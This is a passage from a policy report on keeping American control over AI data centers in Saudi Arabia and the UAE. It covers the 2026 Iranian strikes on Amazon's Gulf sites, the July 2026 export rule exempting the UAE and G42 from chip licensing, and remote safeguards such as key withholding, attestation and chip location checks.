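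Humain has reasons to treat its tenants well. Infra's lending rules call for a project to have customers, signed or in advanced negotiation, for at least half of its capacity when the loan closes. If Humain evicted an American tenant, it would struggle to find another, and its loans might become harder to repay. These incentives are a decent safeguard while Humain is trying to fill its buildings, but they would weaken if the Saudi state came to value the computing more than the rent. The state already owns the builder, the lender and the grid, so it can afford empty data halls for longer than a private developer could.

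AWS's AI Zone is an exception to this pattern. If AWS owns and runs the servers there, it would have more control than OpenAI and Oracle are likely to have in Abu Dhabi, and the Saudi government would have to confiscate an American company's property to get the chips. The zone could also be several times larger than anything Humain is licensed to own, so AWS alone may end up running much of the American-controlled computing in the kingdom.

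The United States still has leverage over Saudi Arabia that it has largely given up in the UAE, because Humain still needs US approval for most of the chips it wants. The weak terms at Humain's sites matter less while this requirement remains. They would matter much more if the United States extended the UAE's exemption to Saudi Arabia before Humain's tenants had obtained stronger terms.

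## The Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

No Gulf government is known to have taken a data center from its American operator. The closest case is the 2026 war with Iran, when Iranian drones and missiles put Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain out of use. Both host governments wanted Amazon to recover, so its experience gives a rough upper limit on what an operator could do from abroad if the host government opposed it.

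The sites belonged to Amazon's ordinary cloud business and predated the chip deals. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022. A region is a group of data centers divided into availability zones, and the UAE region has three. Amazon places the zones far enough apart that if a local failure hits one, the others can keep customers running, but close enough for fast connections between them.

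### The strikes of March

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf neighbours that host American forces. At about 4:30 p.m. on 1 March, a fire broke out in one of Amazon's data center zones in the UAE. In its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, Amazon attributed the fire to "objects that struck the data center". The fire department shut off the power and the backup generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

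The next day, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it, according to a post quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected the recovery "to be prolonged". Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and digital platform stopped working, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not mention AWS, according to The Stack.

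The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Many customers had kept copies in a second zone. This protects against a fire or a power cut, which rarely affects two zones on the same day, but all three zones were within range of the same drones.

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. Another strike hit a site there a day after Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that Amazon said at the end of April that repairs in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months. Amazon also stopped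 billing customers for the affected services. It said some customers' work in the UAE was still running normally, according to Tom's Hardware, so Just Security slightly overstates the outage there when it describes the servers in both countries as offline since early March.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

On 3 April the Revolutionary Guards published a video threatening the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) names the officer responsible as Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), Iran would attack the campus if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The Guards had recently named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati company G42, so Emirati ownership offered no obvious protection.

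The video included a map of the supposed site. Al Dhafra Air Base, near the campus, also came under attack during the war, but no public report describes a strike on the campus itself. A truce followed within days of the video. In July, satellite images reviewed by Just Security suggested that construction was continuing.

### Bahrain in July and Amazon's losses in September

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed after an alleged Iranian attack on three ships on 7 July, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Iran then struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Projectiles hit a site in the town of Askar on 18 and 21 July and another in Zallaq on 24 July, according to data from the non-profit conflict monitor Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, cited by ICT Business. The Guards described the attack as retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power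 plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

Amazon did not confirm the July strikes at the time, and its status page showed no new outage because the Bahrain region was already down, as BTW Media pointed out. The best independent evidence came from European Space Agency satellites. Bloomberg reviewed their images, which supported Iran's claim of damage at both sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

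On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon said it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), an AFP report, quotes the company as saying it had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain for whatever customers had not already moved. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the Bahrain damage covered several zones and exceeded what Amazon's backup systems were designed to withstand. A single drone had damaged one facility in Bahrain in early March, so the later strikes probably account for much of the loss there.

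Amazon was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones. It was replacing damaged equipment and promised an update "in the coming months", according to a copy of its notice on StatusGator.

### What Amazon could do from abroad

By September, most Amazon customers in the UAE region had their work running again elsewhere, from backups or from data they had copied out while it was still accessible. Amazon could help them move, but much depended on the customers, who are responsible for their own remote backups. Some may have had none, since many countries require certain banking or government records to stay within their borders.

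An operator could also move work out during a takeover, but only while it was still connected to the machines. Amazon's customers in Bahrain had only a few weeks to move their work between the first strike and the region's shutdown, which Tom's Hardware dates to between late March and early April. In an open seizure, the host could cut the cables within minutes and would have a strong reason to do so before anyone could wipe the drives. A gradual takeover would leave plenty of time, but the operator might not realise it needed to move anything.

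AI work is also harder to relocate than a banking app, because it needs many advanced chips and few are idle. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs an American company that partners with AWS, says people underestimate how scarce computing capacity is. OpenAI could copy a model from Abu Dhabi to Texas in hours, but finding another 200 megawatts of chips to run it on could take much longer.

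Restoring data from a copy held abroad would work as well after a takeover as after a strike, since the host could not reach the copy. But the copy would protect only the customer. Unlike a drone strike that destroys a server, a seizure would give the host a working machine and any data on it that the host could read, unless the operator had erased the weights or destroyed the keys in time.

Amazon depended on its hosts most in dealing with the hardware. Its staff needed permission from local officials to switch the power back on, and the company said it worked with the authorities on later repairs. At Askar, Bahrain's main telecoms company, Batelco, operates the site that houses Amazon's equipment. Amazon has not reported removing any usable servers from the damaged sites. In a takeover, the host could refuse the operator entry, and the generators would not help the operator if officials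 could order them off, as the fire department did in March.

Replacing equipment is the only step where a government takeover would strengthen the operator's position. Amazon chose to send new machines to the UAE because it wanted to serve customers there again, and it could have withheld them if the government had seized the site.

A takeover would also be harder for outsiders to detect than a strike. Amazon declined to comment beyond its status page posts, and DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities had repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. Satellites eventually supplied some of the missing information because a missile leaves a visible hole in the roof, but a change of control would not be visible from above.

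### What the war does to the cost of a data center

Speed had been one of the Gulf's main attractions. Just Security cites an economic model by two of its article's authors, in which connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months on average before the war, against two years in the United States. The authors then added three costs of the war:

- Construction takes six months longer.
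- Shipping disruption raises construction costs, not counting computing equipment, by 10 percent.
- War insurance costs 0.5 percent of capital spending each year.

With these changes, the return on a data center in the UAE would probably fall below the return on one in the United States. The authors call the assumptions relatively conservative.

The delay is probably the most expensive of the three. At the costs reported for Khazna's site in Ajman, a 100-megawatt data center needs about $270 million of construction and at least $2 billion worth of chips. The higher building costs would add about $27 million once, and the insurance about $11 million a year. If the owner had already bought the chips and they lost their value evenly over five years, six months in storage would waste about $200 million. An owner that could postpone delivery of the chips until the building was ready would lose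 far less.

The estimate also treats the data center as an ordinary investment. This assumption fits a private American company better than G42 or Humain, whose state owners may accept a lower return to have computing capacity in their own countries. If the war mainly deters private investors, the host states could own a larger share of the data centers that are built.

War also makes it harder to keep engineers. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and over 90 percent in Israel. A seizure might also cause foreign engineers to leave, which gives the UAE government a practical reason not to drive out an American operator.

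### The case that investment will continue

The companies involved say the war has not changed their plans. In September Khazna still expected to open the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus in the fourth quarter and said it had seen no slowdown in demand, according to a Bloomberg report in الاقتصادية. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors and still planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity.

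Amazon's decisions are better evidence, because it had lost more than anyone else. Around the start of September, it committed to providing up to 50 megawatts in its Saudi AI Zone by 2028, so it was still willing to build in the Gulf. At two kilowatts per chip, this first step is enough for about 25,000 chips, a sixth of the maximum of 150,000 that Humain had announced. Microsoft planned to open a Saudi region in November.

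Gulf investment also makes it harder for American companies to leave the region. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, raised $49 billion for AI deals in July, and state-backed Gulf investors hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

An adviser at FTI Capital Advisors told Bloomberg that the war had not discouraged local investors, but that foreign investors were split between continuing and waiting. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become high-tech real estate without servers. OpenAI had already scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad, and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus reportedly no longer carried the Stargate name.

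Construction seems likely to continue, at least where a Gulf state is paying. It is less certain that American companies will own and run as many of the data centers as they planned.

### Who defends the sites, and who owes whom

The revised plans for the Abu Dhabi campus include drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment, according to The Straits Times. Officials were also considering blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and extra power and cooling systems. An American operator can install better locks and cameras itself, but it would presumably rely on the Emirati armed forces to operate the interceptors, since private companies do not normally run missile batteries.

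These defences make sense against Iran, but they would also make a takeover easier. Emirati soldiers would always have a legitimate reason to be at the site, and the operator would depend on their goodwill. The UAE could also cite military secrecy to restrict American staff or inspectors, and in wartime it would often be right to do so. An underground data center would be harder for the United States to destroy if it wanted to keep the chips from a hostile owner.

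The UAE also depends on the United States, because its most advanced air defences, Patriot and THAAD, are American systems that need American interceptors. In principle, Washington could respond to the seizure of a data center by slowing deliveries, which is a powerful threat. But it would be reluctant to do so while Iran was still firing, because fewer interceptors would also leave American troops at Al Dhafra and every American-run data center in the country, including Microsoft's, more exposed.

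Before the war, some observers thought Gulf states were investing in American AI partly to secure American protection. The war gave the UAE a different claim to American support, because Iran was attacking it in retaliation for an American and Israeli campaign. Just Security describes the country as a close and vocal supporter of the United States in the war. The UAE was also increasingly frustrated after waiting months for promised chips. These circumstances would have made it awkward for Washington to press for stricter inspections or a promise never to interfere with American machines.

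The US instead removed most of its licence requirements for the UAE in July, which Just Security interprets partly as a reward for that support. There were probably other motives, since officials also wanted to revive stalled investment and the president's family had financial ties to G42's chairman. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return, although Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned.

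## The July 2026 rule that ended licensing for much of the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed the UAE government and ten companies to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. Before that, BIS approved large shipments one at a time and could attach conditions to each. Since July, the Emirati defence ministry can order Nvidia's best chips much as a British ministry can.

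### A better country group and a list of names

The Export Administration Regulations sort countries into groups that help determine what exporters can send there without applying for a licence. The UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, removes it from both and adds it to group A:5, which consists mostly of NATO members and other close allies. Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, whose members coordinate their controls on weapons-related goods. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

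Countries in A:5 normally qualify for License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets exporters send many sensitive goods without an individual licence if they meet conditions on certification, notification and record keeping. For the UAE, these goods include some military items, satellites, and equipment for oil production and nuclear power. The UAE's removal from D:4 also ended a restriction on using American goods in Emirati missiles and drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more.

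Chips follow a separate path. BIS had been enforcing the chip licence requirement in the UAE because the country was in D:4, so the change of group alone would have freed every ordinary buyer there. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted only the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list, which has three classes:

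- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, may receive advanced chips without a licence and may use STA for other goods.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, may receive the chips but may not use STA.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries, may do both. BIS expects them to use STA for equipment such as thermal cameras to guard their data centers.

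The list doesn't limit the number of chips, require anyone to report who uses them, or provide a right of inspection. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) also noted that G42's exemption has no publicly stated quantity limit. A general cap is unlikely to follow, because the head of BIS told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

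### What still needs a licence

Emirati companies that aren't on the list still need a licence for advanced chips, as do state-owned corporations and government contractors. MGX, the mostly state-owned investment fund, therefore needs one too. BIS wrote that it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, but Morgan Lewis points out that this statement is only in the rule's preamble, so each transaction still needs review.

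Khazna, which builds G42's data centers, is not named on the list either. BIS extended the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries but did not say the same for G42's subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether Khazna could receive chips itself. This may not matter much, because G42 can take delivery at any of its addresses in the UAE. The Validated End User programme, by contrast, approves particular sites.

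An unlisted company can ask BIS to add it. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense and Energy departments no part in that decision, although both review applications under the Validated End User programme.

Even listed recipients remain subject to the limits on weapons uses in part 744 of the regulations, which also restricts exports to certain users, such as companies on the Entity List. Chinese-owned companies still need a licence under the 2023 requirement, so a Chinese firm's Dubai office can't buy the chips without one. Sellers are liable if they go ahead knowing that a violation is highly likely. Prosecutors can use these limits to bring cases after a violation, but BIS has to find the violation first, and it can no longer use licence conditions to make G42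 report.

### One rack and four recipients

Suppose Nvidia sells an identical rack, with 72 GB300 chips, to each of four recipients in the UAE, and none of them plans a use that part 744 forbids.

| Recipient | Licence needed for the rack? | May use STA for other goods? | Approval expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defense | No | Yes | No set date |
| G42 | No | No | 6 April 2027 |
| OpenAI's subsidiary | No | Yes | No set date |
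| Unlisted Emirati firm | Yes | No | Not applicable |

The licence requirement also covers transfers inside the UAE, so the list still matters after delivery. G42 or OpenAI's subsidiary could sell its rack to the ministry without a BIS licence, because the ministry is on the list. If the ministry hired an unlisted Emirati contractor to run the rack, the contractor might count as an end user, and the ministry would then need a licence. It could avoid this by hiring Core42 instead.

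The unlisted firm would need a licence to buy the rack from any of the other three, but it could probably rent time on it. BIS has generally treated remote computing as a service, so a cloud customer does not usually count as receiving the chip. Renting to a Chinese customer can still raise problems under part 744, especially if the customer trains models for military use.

The same reasoning changes the legal position after a seizure. If the armed forces had taken over OpenAI's rack before July, the change of user would most likely have been an unlicensed transfer. Now the new user would be on the list, so the transfer would probably need no licence, at least for chips that arrived under the new rule. OpenAI could still complain of expropriation, and the US government could still retaliate. But BIS would lose its simplest legal ground for penalties and need another, such as a forbidden end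 use.

### The host government as owner

Under the earlier arrangements, the UAE government could get access to the chips only through a company, and even G42 had to meet licence conditions. A government agency can now buy the chips outright, put them on a military base and run them with its own staff, with no American there to see how they are used. The UAE would control these chips from the first day, so it would not need to take them over.

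The rule permits such purchases, but the government may not want to make them. So far Abu Dhabi has preferred to rent computing from Microsoft and Core42. It is also unclear how many bodies qualify. Each of the seven emirates has its own administration, and BIS did not specify whether "government agencies of the UAE" includes Abu Dhabi's departments as well as federal ministries.

The rule probably makes an open seizure less likely in ordinary times, because a government that can buy chips has less reason to seize them from Microsoft or OpenAI. That effect is weaker in a crisis, when new chips could take months to arrive and Washington could block them entirely. By then, a government with its own clusters would also have engineers and spare parts it could use at a seized site.

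The rule makes gradual unapproved use harder to identify. Before the rule, if a ministry's share of a G42 cluster had grown from a tenth to a half, an American official would have had grounds to ask whether BIS had approved the increase. Now the ministry could lawfully own the whole cluster, so the official would have to show that the particular use was forbidden.

### G42's deadline

The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, until 6 April 2027. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), published by the law firm Skadden, gives the date as 10 April, but the deadline is 6 April in both places where it appears in the rule.

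In the preamble, BIS explains that if the companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, they will have to apply to keep their approval. But under the binding text, which does not mention nationality, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS could therefore extend G42's approval even if the company were still Emirati. It could also let the approval lapse even if G42 had new owners, though it would have trouble justifying that to them.

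Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what it means to become a US company. Becoming one might mean registering a parent company in Delaware, moving the headquarters, selling most of the shares to Americans or putting Americans in charge. A company could register a Delaware parent in a week without moving any of its staff in Abu Dhabi.

The deadline applies only to new deliveries, so the rule would not require G42 to return chips it already had. Press reports put G42's share of the 2025 framework at 100,000 chips a year. At that rate, it could receive about 75,000 before the deadline, more than twice the number its November 2025 licence allowed. The rule does not cap the number of chips, so the limits are Nvidia's output, G42's money and the electricity at its sites.

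### The reported sale of G42

According to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in July that Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan described the same report more cautiously in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), writing that G42 was only considering selling some of its shares to Americans.

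In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that G42 was also considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect its access to chips. The other option was to set up a new entity in the United States, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to discuss confidential talks.

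A sale would be difficult to arrange. G42 is central to the UAE's AI plans, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is a brother of the country's president. Two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, already own minority stakes in G42, but TNW concludes that these were not enough for Washington. The buyers would presumably need a majority of the voting rights as well as the equity, and Sheikh Tahnoon would have to accept that.

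### What an American owner could and could not change

American ownership would help most with enforcement. If G42's parent company and directors were in the United States, courts there could collect fines and compel testimony, both of which are hard to do with an Emirati company. According to Semafor, the Cloud Act would also let investigators in a criminal case demand data that G42 stores in the UAE. Records of who used the machines could be valuable evidence, unless G42's encryption prevented the parent company from reading them too.

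A majority owner could also replace management, refuse Chinese customers and continue the inspections that licences used to require. If the UAE later wanted to buy back control, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, could examine the deal and recommend that the president block it. A seizure would take property from American shareholders, making it harder for Washington to treat it as an internal Emirati matter.

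The effect of a sale to an American company depends largely on the buyer. A cloud company could send engineers who know how to run a cluster and would notice when something was wrong, while an investment fund might never visit the server hall. Either would have paid a great deal for a business that relies on Emirati government contracts, so it might well lobby Washington against punishing the UAE. If the old management stayed in place, a new American parent would add little beyond a US company for lawyers to contact.

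Whoever owned the machines, they would still be in the host state, which would keep all its physical and legal power over the site. Its security service could therefore still order a local manager to open an account for it without telling the shareholders.

American ownership of G42 would also not affect the list's first class, government agencies, which could go on buying chips directly with no April deadline. Under the current rule, an American-owned G42 could even sell its chips to the armed forces without a licence, though its board could refuse.

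The US government can withdraw permission for future shipments at any time, whoever owns G42. The eight American companies' permission has no expiry date, but it depends on the same list, which BIS created without asking for public comment and could amend the same way. TNW therefore overstates how secure an American company's position is when it argues that ownership attracts G42 because it is the only structure that does not need renewing.

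### The government's reasons and Core42's reply

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran, and its commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology. The rule adds that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and that BIS values its investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

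The Bureau of Industry and Security also announced that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its promise to match its domestic AI projects with investment in American data centers. The UAE had already made that promise in the May 2025 framework, so the announcement supports Just Security's view that the United States asked for little in return.

The rule also ended a dispute inside the US government. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would "no longer be room for debate" within the administration over licences for companies like G42. This was a large practical gain for a company that had waited months for chips, but the debates had also given sceptical officials a chance to ask for tighter conditions.

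Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, answered the critics on 19 July, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). He argued that the UAE's new status would not lead the company to relax its security measures, which it had built with help from the US government and Microsoft (商傳媒, *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全*, 2026).

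Core42 has good reason to keep that promise until April, because it may need BIS to renew its approval. It has already paid for the systems, too. Morgan Lewis expects such systems to shape what Washington asks of other companies in the region, which would give Core42 another reason to maintain them. But a lapse that could have breached a licence condition before July may now break only a public promise. Al Kaissi's assurance covers only his own company's sites, and a ministry that buys its own chips has made no such promise.

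### The critics' case

Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported that the administration had ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department, citing three former officials and two other people familiar with the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised the report in a 5 August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. She wrote that the UAE had long been a hub for smuggling controlled technology to China and the Middle East, and had not tried to join any of the export control regimes. She asked for any analysis the department had done of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence bodies could use G42's chips.

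A Just Security article raises the concern that, besides removing limits on remote access from China, the rule will make the weights of advanced models harder to protect from theft, because Washington now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. The article also predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will seek the same treatment.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the UAE's help to the United States in the war doesn't show that it can keep a data center secure, in a comment The Jerusalem Post quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*. The objection is sound even for someone who trusts the Emirati government completely, because a guard could still be careless or a technician could be bribed.

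Like the old licence conditions, this debate has mostly been about China. But the loss of reporting also matters for a takeover by the UAE itself, because without reports on a cluster, officials are less likely to notice that its use has changed. The critics are right about this, and Core42's reply does not answer them, because any reports it sends to Washington are now largely voluntary.

### The Trump family's ties to G42's chairman

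Critics also question the motive for the rule because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, has a financial connection to President Trump's family. Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. The fullest account is *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats that relies largely on press investigations. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

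Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, joined World Liberty's board after the purchase. Another G42 executive became a strategic adviser to World Liberty while keeping his job at G42. In May 2025, the month of the campus announcement, World Liberty disclosed that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

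On the day BIS announced the rule, Warren called it a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). She put the president's own gain from the World Liberty sale at $263 million. In an August letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), two House Democrats asked Lutnick whether he had ever discussed export policy towards the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified in July that he himself had not taken part in any such conversation.

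The White House denies any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a weak answer, because his sons helped found the company that sold the stake. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, gave a better one in February, when members of Congress asked about the earlier chip approvals. According to TNW, he denied that the UAE had obtained anything it could not otherwise have had, since the administration wants to export AI chips anyway.

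No public evidence shows that the administration issued the rule in return for the payment, and the war and the promised investment could be enough to explain it. Even if the administration's motives were honest, the ties matter for control of the data centers because the regulations leave the response to a violation largely to the president and his appointees. If the UAE government misused its chips, the officials deciding whether to punish it would work for a president whose family has received a large sum from that government's national security adviser.

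## Remote controls on the chips, software and model weights

Since July 2026 Washington has not been able to use licence conditions to supervise new chip deliveries to the UAE government, G42 or the listed American companies. To control a misused data center, it would have to rely largely on the technology, such as an account an American company can close or a key the company can withhold. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless someone abroad renews their permission. Nvidia says its chips contain no such mechanism.

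| Control | Who holds it | Known to be in use at a Gulf site? | Effect in a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and management software | The operator | Yes, at Microsoft's sites | Stops use through the operator's own system |
| Keys to stored model weights | AI lab, cloud company or local partner | Not public | Stops anyone loading the weights again |
| Attestation | Nvidia runs the check | Not public | Reveals altered firmware or fake chips |
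| Signed firmware and updates | Nvidia | Yes, wherever its recent chips run | Makes long-term use harder |
| Location verification | Nvidia and the chips' owner | Not public | Reveals chips that leave the country |
| Licence built into the chip | Nobody yet | No | Would stop the chip when the licence ran out |

### Accounts and management software

A cloud company runs its data centers through management software. When a customer asks for computing power, the software checks the customer's account, finds free machines and starts the job. The company's administrators have more powerful accounts that let them suspend a customer, stop a job or shut down a server. They can do this from another country as long as the site is connected.

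Microsoft has this power over its Azure sites in the UAE, and AWS will presumably have it in its Saudi AI Zone. OpenAI and Oracle should have it at Stargate UAE. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes administrator privileges in the Gulf deals as a lever that the American side can audit or revoke. That is true only where an American company holds the administrator accounts, and local employees hold them at the sites that G42 and Humain run themselves.

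Microsoft used this power against a government customer in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It acted only after *The Guardian* and its partners had reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and it said it had not read the customer's content during its own review. Microsoft could probably stop an Emirati ministry's computing jobs just as easily, but it would first have to learn what the ministry was doing.

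In an open seizure, closing the accounts would lock the new occupants out of Azure but would not disable the chips. Cloud companies also sell versions of their systems that work without an outside connection, partly for governments that worry about being cut off. An operator that supplied such a system in the Gulf would give up most of its ability to stop the work from abroad.

### Encryption keys and stored weights

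An AI lab can encrypt a model's weights before sending them to Abu Dhabi and keep the key on a server in the United States. When a machine in Abu Dhabi needs to load the model, it requests the key from that server. The server checks the request and sends the key, and the machine decrypts the weights into its memory. If the lab stops answering these requests, the weights stored on drives in Abu Dhabi are unreadable.

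Who holds the encryption keys matters more than how strong the encryption is. Many cloud contracts let a local customer or partner hold the keys. If G42 or Humain held the keys to an American lab's weights, the Emirati or Saudi government could ask the company for them instead of trying to break the encryption.

The owner of the weights can also destroy the key, which is much quicker than erasing the file. Overwriting 3 terabytes at 1 gigabyte per second takes 50 minutes, and the operator would have to overwrite every copy. A key is a few dozen bytes long, and destroying it immediately makes every file encrypted with it unreadable. But the owner has to destroy all copies of the key, and can't recall weights that someone has already copied in readable form.

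If the model is already running, the owner has to stop the job as well as withhold the key, and the command has to arrive before the host cuts the connection. A lab could set its machines to erase the weights from memory after losing contact for a few hours, but an ordinary network failure of that length would then shut down the service too.

Confidential computing protects running models from the people who administer the machines. The hardware runs a job in a protected area that the rest of the system, including the administrator's software, cannot read. The key server can withhold a key until the machine proves that it has set up such an area and is running approved software. A G42 administrator could then maintain the machine without being able to read OpenAI's weights.

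Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said publicly whether it protects weights in the UAE this way. A War on the Rocks article proposes making such protection a standard term of Gulf deals. Labs would keep the weights of leading models in protected hardware, obtain independent proof of the hardware's condition and log every access. American auditors could review the logs, which could help expose a gradual takeover by showing when a new user began loading a model. The article also warns that careless key management could let the most valuable models escape into "uncontrolled spaces".

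### Attestation and signed firmware

The proof that the key server asks for is called attestation, a cryptographic check by which a machine shows a remote party what hardware and software it is running. Nvidia described its own version in May 2026 as part of Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centers. The check has four steps:

1. A small program on the server asks the chip for measurements of its settings and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware.
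2. The chip signs the measurements with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service over a secure connection.
4. The service compares them with the values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

Fleet Intelligence repeats the check daily or on request, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. The service supports attestation only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. Attestation is therefore available for the GB300 chips that the US government approved for Microsoft, G42 and Humain, but not for the older A100s, H100s and H200s that Microsoft installed in the UAE.

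Passing attestation shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. It does not show who is using the chip or for what purpose. If a ministry took over a cluster and left the firmware alone, the chips could keep passing. Attestation is more useful in a takeover if a lab releases the keys to its model weights only to machines that pass.

Nvidia also controls which firmware its chips will accept. A chip installs a new version only if it carries a valid signature made with Nvidia's private signing key. If Washington told Nvidia to stop supplying updates to a seized site, the chips would keep running on the firmware they had, but the new operator would miss later fixes for faults and security flaws and might be unable to use some newer AI software.

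Nvidia could in principle write an update that shut the chips down. But the operator normally decides when to install updates, and a government that had just seized a data center would be very unlikely to install one from Nvidia.

### Location verification

A chip's distance from a known server can be estimated from the time it takes to answer a message. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of delay allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometres:

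maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Abu Dhabi gets an answer from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. Beijing is about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so an answer from there would take at least 60 milliseconds. Cable detours and equipment delays slow real networks, which makes chips look farther away than they are. Several servers in different places can narrow down where the chip is.

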